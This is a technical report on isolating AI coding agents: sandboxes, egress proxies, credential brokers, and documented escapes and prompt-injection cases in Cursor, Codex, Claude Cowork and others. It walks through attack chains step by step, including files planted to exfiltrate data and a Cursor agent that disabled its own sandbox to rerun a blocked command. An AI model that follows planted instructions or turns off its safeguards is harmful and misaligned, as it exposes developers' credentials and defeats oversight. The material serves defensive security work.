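Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, because an attacker can use whichever is open to get around the limit on the other.

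| Limits in force | What an attacker who steers the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Files only | Send out any file the agent can read, download malware, or open a remote connection to the machine |
| Network only | Delete or change any of the developer's files, including a start-up file that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access |
| Both | Damage the project, and misuse any destination the network rules allow |

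Many sandboxes restrict writing more tightly than reading. Claude Code's optional sandbox lets commands read files across the machine but write only inside the project, and it blocks the network by default. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests such systems by attacking them, similarly considers it mandatory to block unknown network destinations, writes outside the project, and changes to configuration files anywhere, but only recommends blocking reads outside the project. Looser limits on reading make sense while the network is closed, because the agent can't send out what it reads. Limits on reading become much more important once the rules allow even one destination.

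### What can the operating system enforce?

A program can open a file or a network connection only through a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An operating-system sandbox makes the kernel refuse some of these requests, and the same restrictions apply to any programs that a command starts. A harness can inspect a command before running it but, as NVIDIA points out, has no control over what the command starts afterwards.

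On macOS, coding agents use Seatbelt, which restricts a command to the files and system calls permitted by a written profile. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Cursor chose it anyway, partly because major applications such as Chrome still depend on it (Haugland, 2026, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*). Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run.

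Linux offers several mechanisms, which developers combine:

- Namespaces give a process its own view of the machine, with separate files, processes and network connections. A tool called bubblewrap sets them up. Codex uses it to make the whole file system read-only, reopen the project for writing, and cut the command off from the network.
- Landlock restricts which folders a process can read or write and which network ports it can connect to. A program can apply it without administrator rights. It can't restrict connections by website name.
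- Seccomp filters system calls by type. It can forbid a dangerous type of call outright, but it can't easily see which file a call refers to, so it can't replace Landlock.

Coding agents are harder to isolate on Windows. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex and Gemini CLI run commands with reduced privileges on Windows. Cursor instead runs its Linux sandbox inside Windows's built-in Linux environment because, according to Haugland, the native Windows mechanisms mostly suit browsers rather than general developer tools.

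### Containers, virtual machines and the cloud

Operating-system sandboxes share the machine's kernel, and so do ordinary containers, which package a program with its own files, so a flaw in the kernel could let hostile code escape from either. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs under a hypervisor, software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. gVisor is a middle option between containers and virtual machines. It handles a container's system calls in a separate program, so fewer of them reach the machine's kernel.

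A sandbox with stronger isolation doesn't always take longer to start. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox built on Landlock and seccomp, and compares its approximate start-up time with those of other tools.

| Tool | What separates the agent from the machine | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Kernel rules | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap | Namespaces | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | A microVM with its own kernel | 100 ms |
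| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | 200 ms |
| Docker, without administrator rights | Namespaces and a separate set of files | 300 ms |

Wang and Zheng tested only Sandlock and Docker against an unprotected machine, so the other figures are rough. Sandlock added about 5 ms to a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. Redis, a widely used database, ran as fast in Sandlock as on the unprotected machine, but at about 76% of that speed in Docker. Wang and Zheng ran these tests on one workstation and call the results preliminary. Sandlock also correctly allowed or blocked actions in all ten cases they checked, but they didn't test it against a determined attacker. It doesn't protect against flaws in the shared kernel, and they recommend a microVM for hostile programs from many users.

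These start-up times matter little for most coding work. An agent that runs 50 commands would lose about 15 seconds if it started a new Docker container for each one, and a third of a second with Sandlock. A harness can also keep one container running for the whole session, so that it starts only once. But old secrets, downloads and scripts then pile up inside it, so NVIDIA advises teams to rebuild long-running environments regularly. NVIDIA also recommends virtual machines over sandboxes that share a kernel, because the overhead of virtual machines is often small compared with the time a model takes to respond.

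For local agents on macOS, Cursor rejected virtual machines because of their start-up time and memory use, and containers because they run only Linux programs. Developers of Mac software may therefore have to let an agent share the host's kernel, since an agent that can't build their application is of little use.

Virtual machines can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran the whole of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, so the product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside, so the agent can still respond and help diagnose the problem if the virtual machine fails. Corporate security software also can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace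 live monitoring.

A hosted environment moves the agent's work to another computer. Claude Code's web version gives each session its own sandbox in the cloud, so hostile code in the sandbox can't reach the developer's personal files. Cursor's team gave each cloud agent its own virtual machine, for reasons Alexi Robbins explains in a talk introduced by Anthropic (2026). Local agents compete for resources on the developer's computer, while hosted agents can test their work in parallel. Robbins's team says these agents produce more than 30% of the changes that Cursor merges into its own code. A team that uses hosted agents has to recreate its project's set-up in the cloud and give the provider access to its code. The agents can't reach files or test databases on the developer's machine unless someone copies or connects them.

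### Which agents come with isolation?

In the July 2026 versions of eleven agents, Barbaste and colleagues found five approaches.

| Isolation | Agents |
|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox for macOS, Linux and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Optional operating-system sandbox | Claude Code |
| A choice of containers or other environments | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| None by default, but available through extensions | Pi |
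| None | Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw |

A built-in sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, but some large projects don't have one. Hermes has about 642,000 lines and OpenCode about 578,000, and neither isolates commands that run directly on the developer's machine. Hermes's developers put more work into scanning files, memory and tool descriptions for planted instructions. Hermes also refuses a short list of catastrophic commands, even when the user has turned approval off. OpenCode parses each shell command to decide whether it needs permission.

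Pi is the only one of the eleven whose documentation defends the lack of protection as a principle. It says a partial sandbox inside the agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". NVIDIA's guidance supports part of this argument. Many products sandbox only shell commands and leave file editors, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) outside. A developer might reasonably assume that a "sandbox" covers them all. However, Pi's argument is a reason to put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, not to run it with the developer's full permissions, as Pi does by default.

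Sandboxes are becoming more common in code editors. Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default. In February 2026, about a third of Cursor requests on supported systems ran in a sandbox.

### How does a proxy control the network?

Blocking the network completely is simple, but an agent often needs to download packages or consult documentation. The usual way to control egress (data leaving the agent's environment) is to route network requests through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards them. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the internet only through the proxy, which checks each requested domain against an allowlist of approved destinations and asks the developer about any new one.

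Data can also leak through DNS, the system that translates domain names into numeric addresses. An agent can hide a secret in the name it looks up, and whoever runs that domain's DNS server can read it. NVIDIA recommends sending DNS lookups only to trusted servers. Sandlock looks up the permitted names once, at startup, and keeps those addresses fixed.

An approved domain may offer more functions than the developer intended. Anthropic describes a case in which an outside researcher exploited this in Claude Cowork:

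1. The researcher placed a malicious file in the folder that the agent could use. It contained hidden instructions and a key to the researcher's own Anthropic account.
2. The agent read the instructions and collected other files from the folder.
3. It uploaded them to Anthropic's servers with the researcher's key.
4. The proxy recognised an approved domain and let the upload through.

The virtual machine worked as intended, but the files still reached someone else's account. Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, which accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session's own token. The company now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", since approving a domain permits everything an agent can do there.

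Finer rules can restrict the type of request, such as allowing downloads but not uploads, and the part of a website it goes to. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy must decrypt requests to enforce these rules. Decryption requires programs in the sandbox to trust an additional security certificate, so Wang and Zheng make it optional in Sandlock. Without decryption, the proxy can check only the destination.

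Checking individual destinations adds too little delay to affect most work. Sandlock's checks add about 35 microseconds to a short exchange of messages, while a call to a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. Mistakes in the proxy are a greater concern. Anthropic reports that established components such as gVisor and the hypervisor have been dependable, but that its own proxy failed.

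### How can an agent use a secret without seeing it?

An agent can't leak a credential it never receives. NVIDIA advises teams to start the sandbox with few or no credentials and add only those the task requires, preferably through a credential broker. A broker is a separate service that keeps long-lived secrets outside the sandbox and issues temporary tokens for particular jobs, so a stolen token soon stops working.

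A proxy can go further and keep the real credential out of the sandbox altogether. When Claude Code's web version saves a change to GitHub, it works like this:

1. The version-control program in the sandbox contacts a proxy, using a limited credential that works only there.
2. The proxy checks that credential and the requested change, including whether it goes to the permitted branch.
3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the real GitHub token and forwards it.

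Cloudflare's hosted sandboxes also add credentials at the proxy. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) gives the agent a placeholder instead of a secret. Its proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret only if the destination, request type and web path all match that secret's rules. Checking only the destination would be too weak, because an agent allowed to comment on a GitHub issue could use the same token to publish private code there.

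These systems prevent credential theft more reliably than credential misuse. An agent with a brokered token can still do anything the token and the proxy allow. The GitHub leak was misuse of this kind, so a broker alone wouldn't have prevented it.

### One policy for "fix the failing test"

Suppose the failing test belongs to a JavaScript project that depends on outside packages. A strict policy based mainly on NVIDIA's guidance could give the agent:

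- read and write access to the project, except for its version history and the agent's configuration files;
- read-only access to system libraries and programming tools;
- an empty home directory and a private folder for temporary files;
- permission to download from one package registry, a site that distributes software packages, but no other network access;
- no credentials, including in environment variables (settings that programs inherit from the system).

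Anything else would need the developer's approval. The policy must also cover the agent's own file tools, since they could otherwise change files that the sandboxed shell can't reach.

Hiding the developer's home directory is safer than blocking a list of sensitive files. On Linux, Zhao's system hides the home directory and restores only the programming tools and package caches that the agent needs, so a secret stays hidden even if it is in an unusual place. On macOS, the system blocks a list of sensitive locations, so it doesn't protect secrets stored elsewhere.

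Installing packages and running tests also require different permissions. The installer has to reach the registry and write to the package folder, but most tests don't need to do either. Sandlock can detect when the test program starts and cut off the network for the rest of the run. A fixed policy would leave the network open throughout.

| What happens | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An installation script searches for login keys and cloud tokens, as in the Nx attack | Stopped | The home directory is empty and the environment contains no secrets |
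| A planted instruction sends source code to an attacker's website | Stopped | The proxy allows only the package registry |
| A disguised link redirects an edit to the developer's login keys, as in GhostApproval | Stopped | The real file isn't visible in the sandbox |
| The agent deletes source files | Permitted | It needs to edit the project, though the developer can recover saved versions |
| The agent adds a backdoor or weakens the test | Permitted | The sandbox can't tell a good edit from a bad one |
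| The agent installs a malicious package | Permitted | Anyone can publish on many registries, though the package's code stays inside the sandbox |

The last three results matter because the project eventually leaves the sandbox. A developer may run the altered code, or other software may use a file that the agent changed without checking it. Data could also leave through the registry if it accepts uploads and the proxy checks only the domain, much as data left through Anthropic's own servers in the Cowork case.

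The same policy would interfere with a lot of honest work. The agent couldn't:

- run a test that uses a remote database or a live web service;
- install a private package that requires a credential, or download code directly from GitHub;
- look up an unfamiliar error online;
- install a missing system library or a browser for testing;
- save the fix to the project's version history.

A team can easily solve some of these problems by using a local copy of the database, preparing the environment in advance, or letting the developer save the finished change. But Haugland reports that even basic build and test steps often need unexpected permissions. Wang and Zheng ran unmodified common tools such as Python, Node and pytest in Sandlock, but first had to give the tools access to their temporary folders. They haven't yet tested a wide range of developer tools.

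### How many interruptions does isolation save?

Vendors report that sandboxed agents interrupt developers much less often. Anthropic says that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code, and Cursor says that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These figures don't show which sandbox works better, because Anthropic counted prompts, Cursor counted stops, and the two products started from different approval rules. Neither company describes a randomised comparison, so part of the difference could be due to easier tasks if developers used the sandbox mostly for those.

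Zhao applied different approval rules to 28,087 tool calls from 52 recorded coding sessions.

| Approval rule | Tool calls that would cause a prompt |
|---|---|
| Ask before each change | 53.31% |
| Automatically allow project edits and a list of common development commands | 28.54% |
| Use a sandbox with a separate copy of the project | 4.97% |
| Use Aegis OS, with some approvals that last for a set time | 1.12% |

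The allowlist still caused many prompts because 39% of the shell commands joined several operations together or contained a short script. A rule that allows one familiar command can't safely allow whatever else is attached to it. A sandbox can run the whole command without first analyzing what it does.

These percentages come from recordings, so they show how often each rule would have prompted the user, not whether the agent could have finished its work inside the sandbox. In five live sessions with Aegis OS, 1.72% of tool calls caused a prompt, but Zhao was using it to develop Aegis OS itself. Zhao reports that all 80 of his attacks worked without protection and none worked with Aegis OS. An independent test would be much more convincing, because he designed both the system and the attacks, and the macOS blocklist includes the folder name he gives as an example of an unexpected place for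 secrets.

Aegis OS also has the agent edit a temporary copy of the project, and the developer reviews the combined changes before they reach the original. The developer makes one larger decision instead of many small ones, but may skim a long list of changes just as they would an approval prompt. Aegis OS therefore requires separate approval for changes to build scripts and other sensitive files, even if an earlier approval is still active.

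Isolation, unlike the rules that people set in Yan's experiment, removes approval prompts for actions whose worst outcome the developer has already accepted. If the agent can damage only a disposable copy of the project, it can run tests all night without anyone approving each command. The developer could then review the finished work instead of supervising every step.

### What makes a sandbox hard to live with?

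An agent may not understand why a command failed. Cursor found that its agents kept retrying blocked commands without requesting the necessary permission. It changed the harness to report which restriction caused each failure and sometimes suggest asking for more access. The agents then recovered from failures much better, and their scores on Cursor's internal tests improved significantly.

These requests also give an attacker a way to argue for an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired developer's click can lead that process to run a command without protection. The original version of Claude Cowork had no component that could grant an exception, which made it more secure in this respect but left users with a legitimate need unable to get one.

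NVIDIA wants developers to approve each exception separately, because an attacker could later use the approval for one legitimate change to make a different one. On a project that needs many exceptions, this would bring back the constant prompts that isolation was supposed to remove. A team can reduce these prompts by preparing packages and test services in advance, so the agent rarely has to leave the sandbox.

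Much of the effort of isolating an agent therefore comes before it starts work. A project with automated tests, public packages and no live services may need little preparation. An old application that depends on a company database, private packages and the settings on one developer's laptop could take days to prepare. Developers of such applications have the most reason to turn the sandbox off.

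## Why can an isolated agent still harm the machine outside?

A sandbox limits the agent and the commands it starts, but usually not the developer's other software. The editor, its extensions and the version-control tools run outside the sandbox on the developer's own machine (the host), with the developer's full permissions. They read the project folder that the agent writes to, so an attacker who steers the agent can have it write files there for one of these programs to act on.

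A typical attack has four steps:

1. The agent reads hostile text, such as a planted instruction in a README file.
2. The agent writes a file inside the project, as the sandbox permits.
3. A program outside the sandbox reads the file during routine work and runs whatever the file tells it to run.
4. The attacker's code now has the developer's permissions.

The third step works because a project folder holds not only source code but also settings that name the interpreter, build commands, and scripts to run at certain moments. According to the technology news site Techzine, editors automatically look for interpreters, process Git's records and run tasks. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, argue that this automation relies on an old assumption that people write these files and review them in the usual way.

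A malicious repository could always contain such a file, which is partly why workspace trust exists. With an agent, the file can also appear later, in a project that the developer wrote and has good reason to trust. The next program may use it almost immediately. Cohen and colleagues describe handoffs that take microseconds and involve no network traffic, so an egress proxy would not detect them.

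### IDEsaster and the features editors already had

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published more than 30 vulnerabilities under the name IDEsaster. According to The Hacker News (2025), they affected Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, among others. The attacks combined a planted instruction with the tools' legitimate features to steal data or run code.

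An agent could leak data through a settings file that the editor reads. Many editors check such a file against a schema, which describes what the file may contain, and download the schema from an address given in the file. A planted instruction could lead the agent to read a secret and then write a settings file whose schema address points to the attacker's server and includes the secret. Both steps are ordinary uses of the agent's file tools. When the editor requests the schema, it sends the secret to that server. To run code instead, an attacker needs a different feature, such as a setting that names the program the editor runs to check for errors.

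The agent's developers may see only a permitted edit, while the editor's developers see a feature that has worked safely for years. Marzouk argues that vendors of AI IDEs leave the underlying editor out of their threat models.

He told The Hacker News he was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every AI IDE he tested. This is partly because Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro all build on the open-source version of VS Code and inherit its features. But Zed has its own editor and Junie runs in JetBrains editors, so the problem is not confined to one code base.

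Twenty-four of the vulnerabilities received CVE identifiers, which do not guarantee a fix. Vendors patched some of the flaws, including the Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in August 2025. When a vendor fixes one feature, attackers can still use the others. Seven months after IDEsaster, researchers reported new attacks of the same kind on Cursor, one of the products Marzouk had tested.

### Seven escapes from four products

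Cohen and colleagues at the company Pillar Security found and reproduced seven ways past the limits of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's AI IDE.

| Product | What the agent could change or use | What then acted outside the limits | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The interpreter in a project's Python environment | Cursor's Python extension, while looking for interpreters | Fixed |
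| Cursor | Git settings in a folder without the usual name | Cursor's Git extension | Patched in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A hook in a .claude configuration folder | The software that runs hooks | Patched in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | A task file for the editor | The editor's task runner | Downgraded by Google, no fix listed |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | A connection to Docker on the same machine | Docker's background service | Fixed |
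| Codex CLI | A Git command on the list of safe commands | Git, when given unusual arguments | Patched in version 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox left open | macOS | Downgraded by Google, no fix listed |

Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted component would later run, load, scan or treat as safe. In each of the first four escapes, for example, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and an unsandboxed program later executed something because of it.

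Docker runs containers through a background service that has broad access to the host and accepts requests from other programs over a local connection. An agent that can reach this connection can ask the service to do things the agent's own sandbox forbids. For example, it can have Docker write files outside the project even when the sandbox blocks the agent from writing there.

The Codex escape came from a rule that approved commands by name. The Git command involved normally just displays a past change, so it was on the list of commands that Codex ran without asking. But Git has many options that make a harmless-looking command write files or start other programs. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a rule has to check the whole command, including its arguments, the folder it runs in, the configuration it loads and its possible side effects.

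In the last case, the sandbox itself was too permissive. Antigravity's macOS profile allowed everything by default except a list of dangerous operations, so the list had to be complete. The Next Web's headline, *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, therefore describes the first four escapes better than this one. A profile that blocks everything by default avoids this problem but tends to stop more legitimate work.

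OpenAI rated the Codex flaw as high severity and paid a bounty for it. Google praised both Antigravity reports but downgraded them as difficult to exploit, because an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing a planted instruction. Google's reasoning is fair as to how often such an attack would succeed, though Cohen and colleagues' overview gives no success rates. It is a weaker argument about the sandbox, which is meant to limit the damage after someone has already steered the agent.

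Pillar Security sells a product that monitors these handoffs, so it has a commercial interest in presenting them as a serious problem. The vendors' fixes are better evidence that the flaws were real than Pillar's assessment is.

It can be hard for users to find out whether a flaw has been patched. In October 2026 Pillar disclosed a flaw in the open-source coding agent OpenCode when it runs on Windows or in Windows's built-in Linux environment. A malicious MCP server could supply a web address during sign-in, and OpenCode passed it to the Windows command shell in a way that let the shell treat part of it as a command. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, called malicious MCP servers "outside their threat model". Anomaly still patched the flaw on 28 September in version 1.18.33, but without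 a CVE identifier or a security advisory. Pillar warned that ordinary vulnerability scanners would therefore not flag the older versions.

### EMBRACE and the browser inside the editor

Many coding tools now include a browser, which the agent uses to preview an application or read documentation. On 29 October 2026 the company Forever Security published flaws in five of these browsers under the name EMBRACE. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), an article on a German AI site, explains that each tool had given its browser abilities that a normal browser would never give a web page.

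An ordinary browser treats every page as potentially hostile. A page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser can write in the address bar. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that one of these protections failed in each product, after vendors loosened them so the AI could preview projects and read tabs.

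| Product | What a page could do | Vendor's response | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a command on the machine | Never replied | Patched on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address in the address bar | Fixed it before Forever Security filed a report | Fixed on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | Read files anywhere on the disk | Anthropic declined the report | Not among the flaws still open |
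| VS Code | Read files anywhere on the disk | Microsoft declined the report | Open |
| Codex | Read files anywhere on the disk | OpenAI had not replied since July | Open |

In the file-reading attack, a developer asks the assistant to set up a project that looks like an ordinary financial report, and the assistant offers a link to a page in the project. A single click opens the page in the built-in browser, and nothing else visible happens. In Forever Security's test, the page collected login keys, access tokens and files containing secret settings, and sent them out.

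Claude Desktop and VS Code tried to confine a local page to its project folder, but they checked only the page and not the background scripts it could start. Codex had no such check. In all three products, a sandbox around the agent's shell would not have helped, because the browser read the files.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports, arguing that the developer had trusted the folder. Other researchers had already disputed that argument in the cases of TrustFall and GhostApproval. Anthropic was also inconsistent, declining the report that Forever Security filed on 23 July but accepting one that Noma Security filed the next day.

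Cursor's flaw involved the agent more directly. A web page showed the developer a harmless-looking button with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer could approve with one keypress. The sandbox stopped the first attempt, so the agent disabled it and ran the command again. The test only opened Calculator, but a real attacker could have started anything the developer could run. The attack depends on the model and doesn't work every time.

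Accounts of that last step differ. According to the summary of Smith (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, malicious pages can persuade agents to disable their own safeguards, but Help Net Security reports that nothing on the page told the agent to do so. If that is right, a scan for planted instructions could catch the original command but not the decision to turn off the sandbox. Willison's term for Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, a "confused environment attack", also fits this step. A sandbox that the agent can turn off is not a fully deterministic defence, because its protection depends partly on what the model does after a command fails.

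KIberblick notes that the report is partly an advertisement, because Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, but considers the technical details well documented. The general problem is also older than EMBRACE. In January, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) showed that poor isolation in several AI-driven browsers allowed attacks similar to those web developers had spent years learning to prevent, including leaks of data from one website to another.

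### Where does the boundary have to be?

Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent's reach includes "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts". So it isn't enough for a sandbox to protect every file outside the project. The agent writes its output to the project folder, and the editor, Git, the build tool and any other agent the developer uses read from that same folder.

EMBRACE suggests extending the rule beyond files. The assistant's link was also output, and the developer had little reason to trust it less than any other link in the program. To find its real boundary, a team would need to list everything the agent can write, display or send to a local service, and then the programs outside the sandbox that act on each item.

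No vendor can complete that list, because developers install their own extensions and background services. Vendors can still answer the questions that Cohen and colleagues recommend asking before buying a tool, such as which host components trust the agent's files, which local services the agent can reach and which commands skip approval. These questions are more informative than asking whether a product has a sandbox, since Cursor had one in every case above.

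### What do the remedies cost?

The easiest remedy is to write-protect the configuration files that make other programs run code. Ordinary code can enforce this, and most tasks are unaffected, because fixing a bug rarely requires changing the editor's task settings or Git's configuration. When a task does require such a change, the developer can approve it separately.

It is hard to know every file that needs protection. Cursor's rules identified Git settings by path, so they missed settings in a folder with a different name. The hook escape used a folder named after another company's agent, and a list of Cursor's own files could easily omit that folder. Some files also have to stay writable. To install a Python package, an agent must change the project's Python environment, which contained the interpreter that Cursor's extension ran.

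Vendors could instead restrict the programs that read these files. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same policy as the agent where possible, and limiting automatic searches that execute programs supplied by the project. This works even for files that nobody thought to protect, as long as the restrictions apply to the helper that reads them. It is less convenient for developers, though. Error checking and code completion might not work in a new project until the developer has chosen an interpreter, and an extension that needs a company database would need an exception.

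A more thorough option is to put the whole IDE inside a virtual machine. The editor, its extensions, Git and Docker then all run there, so an attack through any of them gives the attacker control of the virtual machine instead of the laptop. This would have contained the first five escapes in the Pillar table if Docker's service also ran inside the virtual machine.

However, the developer now has to do everything else inside the virtual machine too. If they sign in to GitHub or a cloud service there, the attacker can reach those credentials unless a broker keeps them outside. Some remote set-ups leave the editor's window on the host and move only the rest. If the built-in browser stays with the window, a page like the one in EMBRACE could still open on the developer's own machine.

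Disposable workspaces limit how long a planted file can survive. The agent works in a fresh copy of the project, and the harness deletes the copy after the task, along with any altered interpreter or hook. This also deletes downloaded packages, caches and test data, which the team must rebuild for each task if it needs them. The host's software must also not open the workspace. If a developer opens the copy in their normal editor to check progress, the editor may load the planted configuration before the copy is deleted.

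The way the agent's work returns to the developer's machine greatly affects the risk to that machine. A shared folder exposes the host to every file the agent has touched. A Git patch, which lists changes to tracked files, normally leaves behind the Python environment and Git's own settings and hooks. The harness can then check the patch by rule and flag any change to a task file, build script or hook configuration for separate review, as Aegis OS does for build scripts. This review takes the developer's attention, especially if the patch is large.

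Review before export is also the last check on the code. When the developer runs the repaired program on the host, the agent's changes run with full permissions, even if the agent was isolated when it wrote them. A flagged build script may be easy to inspect, but a well-hidden backdoor in 2,000 lines of new code is hard to find. Running the tests in the virtual machine first helps only if the harmful code does something noticeable there. Developers can avoid this risk by never running the program on their own machine, which is practical for a web service but much less so for a desktop application.

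For the failing test, a sensible arrangement would be for the agent to repair the code and run the test in a disposable container with no credentials and no connection to the host's Docker service. The developer then receives a patch. If the patch changes one source file, a brief review is probably enough. If it also changes a build script, the harness shows that change separately and prompts for an explanation of why the test repair needed it.

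This arrangement suits work that a developer hands over and collects later. It suits developers who want to see each edit in their own editor as the agent makes it much less well, because the editor has to read the agent's files immediately, before anyone can review them. These developers can move the whole editor into a virtual machine, or keep it on the host and rely on protected configuration and restricted extensions, with the risk that the vendor has missed a file that needed protection.

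## Which inputs can be validated, and which cannot?

A harness can check a file path, a command or a plugin's version with ordinary code, because each has a formal structure. Nothing in English grammar marks which sentences in a README or an error message the agent may obey, so checking such text depends on judgement, usually a model's. Jha and colleagues conclude that most defences for coding agents rely on a model's judgement and address isolated threats.

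### What can ordinary code check?

Each tool has a schema that lists its parameters and the values each one accepts. Before running a tool call, the harness can reject it if a parameter is missing, contains text instead of a number, or has a value that isn't on the permitted list.

The protection depends on how narrow the schema is. Suppose a tool runs tests, and its only parameter must be the name of an existing test. A planted instruction might make the model pick the wrong test, but it can't turn the tool call into a file upload. A general shell tool also has only one parameter, but that parameter accepts any text, so the schema check lets every command through.

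Schema validation also can't stop a harmful tool call that matches a schema the attacker wrote. For example, a poisoned tool on an attacker's server, like Huang and colleagues' calculator, could list a parameter for the contents of private files, and a call that included those contents would be valid.

Before writing to a file, the harness should work out where the path really leads and compare that destination with the permitted folders, because a path can leave the project through parent folders or a symbolic link, as in GhostApproval. It can't leave this check to the model. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Amazon Q Developer's agent correctly identified the link in its reasoning and wrote to the file anyway. Another program can also swap the link between the check and the write, so a careful harness opens the file first and then checks what it has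 opened.

### Why is it weak to match command strings?

A command allowlist compares the text of a command with a set of approved patterns. This works for a program that does one simple thing, such as printing the name of the current folder. But many development tools start other programs. A test runner executes test code, a build tool runs the steps in a build file, and some file-search tools can run a command on every file they find. An allowlist that approves one of these tools by name also approves whatever the tool can start.

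Even an allowlist with only one entry, the exact command for running the project's tests, has this problem:

1. A planted instruction leads the agent to edit a test file, which needs no approval.
2. The agent runs the test command, which matches the allowlist exactly.
3. The test runner executes the new code with whatever permissions the agent has.

A stricter pattern wouldn't help, because the command is identical to the one the agent normally runs. The harmful part is in a file that the allowlist doesn't check.

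Better rules solve some problems. The harness can split a command into a program and its arguments, then start the program directly, without a shell that might treat part of the text as a second command. It can also approve particular arguments instead of whole programs, which would have blocked the unusual Git arguments in the Codex escape. These rules are worth having because they reduce approval prompts, but programs that run other programs need a sandbox to limit them.

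### Plugin4Shell and the check that nobody made

A plugin's code can change after review. The usual protection is to pin the plugin, so that the agent installs only the reviewed version. Many plugins live in Git repositories, where Git computes an identifier for each saved version (a commit) from its contents. This identifier is called a SHA, after the algorithm used to compute it, and is usually 40 characters long. Any change to the code produces a different SHA, so pinning a plugin to a SHA should ensure that the agent installs exactly the code that was reviewed.

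*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all failed to provide this guarantee. Each agent asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked which commit had arrived. In three of the agents, an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make Git supply different code by giving a branch, which is a separate line of development, the same name as the pinned identifier. Gemini CLI fetched commits differently but had a separate flaw with the same result, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*.

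The attack could reach plugins that developers had already installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace pinned a newer version, the agent could fetch the attacker's code without the user doing anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes how an attacker can publish a useful plugin and turn it malicious later, or take over the repository of a plugin that people already trust. ("RCE" is remote code execution, which means running code on someone else's machine.) AIR says that a malicious skill it had built for earlier research reached more than 26,000 agents, and that takeovers of 925 skills affected another 134,000.

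AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. When AIR published its account, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google had deprecated Gemini CLI instead of patching it, and advised users to move to Antigravity. GitHub replied that its own site rejects branch names that imitate commit identifiers. AIR convincingly answered that Copilot also supports repositories on other sites, and that some of those, including Bitbucket, accept such names. A marketplace that allowed only GitHub repositories could block the branch attack, but not the one on Gemini CLI.

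AIR has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter and says that customers who used them were not affected. The patches from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR's claim to have found the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem is less persuasive, given the tampered Amazon Q extension of July 2025 and the unauthorised Cline release of February 2026.

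The remedy is to compare the received code's identifier with the pinned one and refuse to run the code if they differ. Because that comparison has a right answer, the vendors could fix the flaw completely once they knew about it.

A harness can protect MCP tool descriptions in a similar way. It stores a fingerprint of the description that the developer approved and asks for approval again if the description changes. This stops a rug pull, but a description that was malicious when the developer approved it will still match its fingerprint. Tool results can't be checked this way, because they are supposed to change with every call.

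### How can a model separate instructions from data?

The simplest check for text without a formal structure is a list of forbidden phrases. David C advises developers to be wary of it, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Researchers have developed four methods that are more serious.

In spotlighting, the harness adds markers that distinguish outside text from the developer's request, and a standing instruction tells the model how to treat each. David C notes that Microsoft found such marking makes injection harder. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both techniques add little overhead and require no training, but they depend on the model giving the markers or the repeated request more weight than anything the attacker writes.

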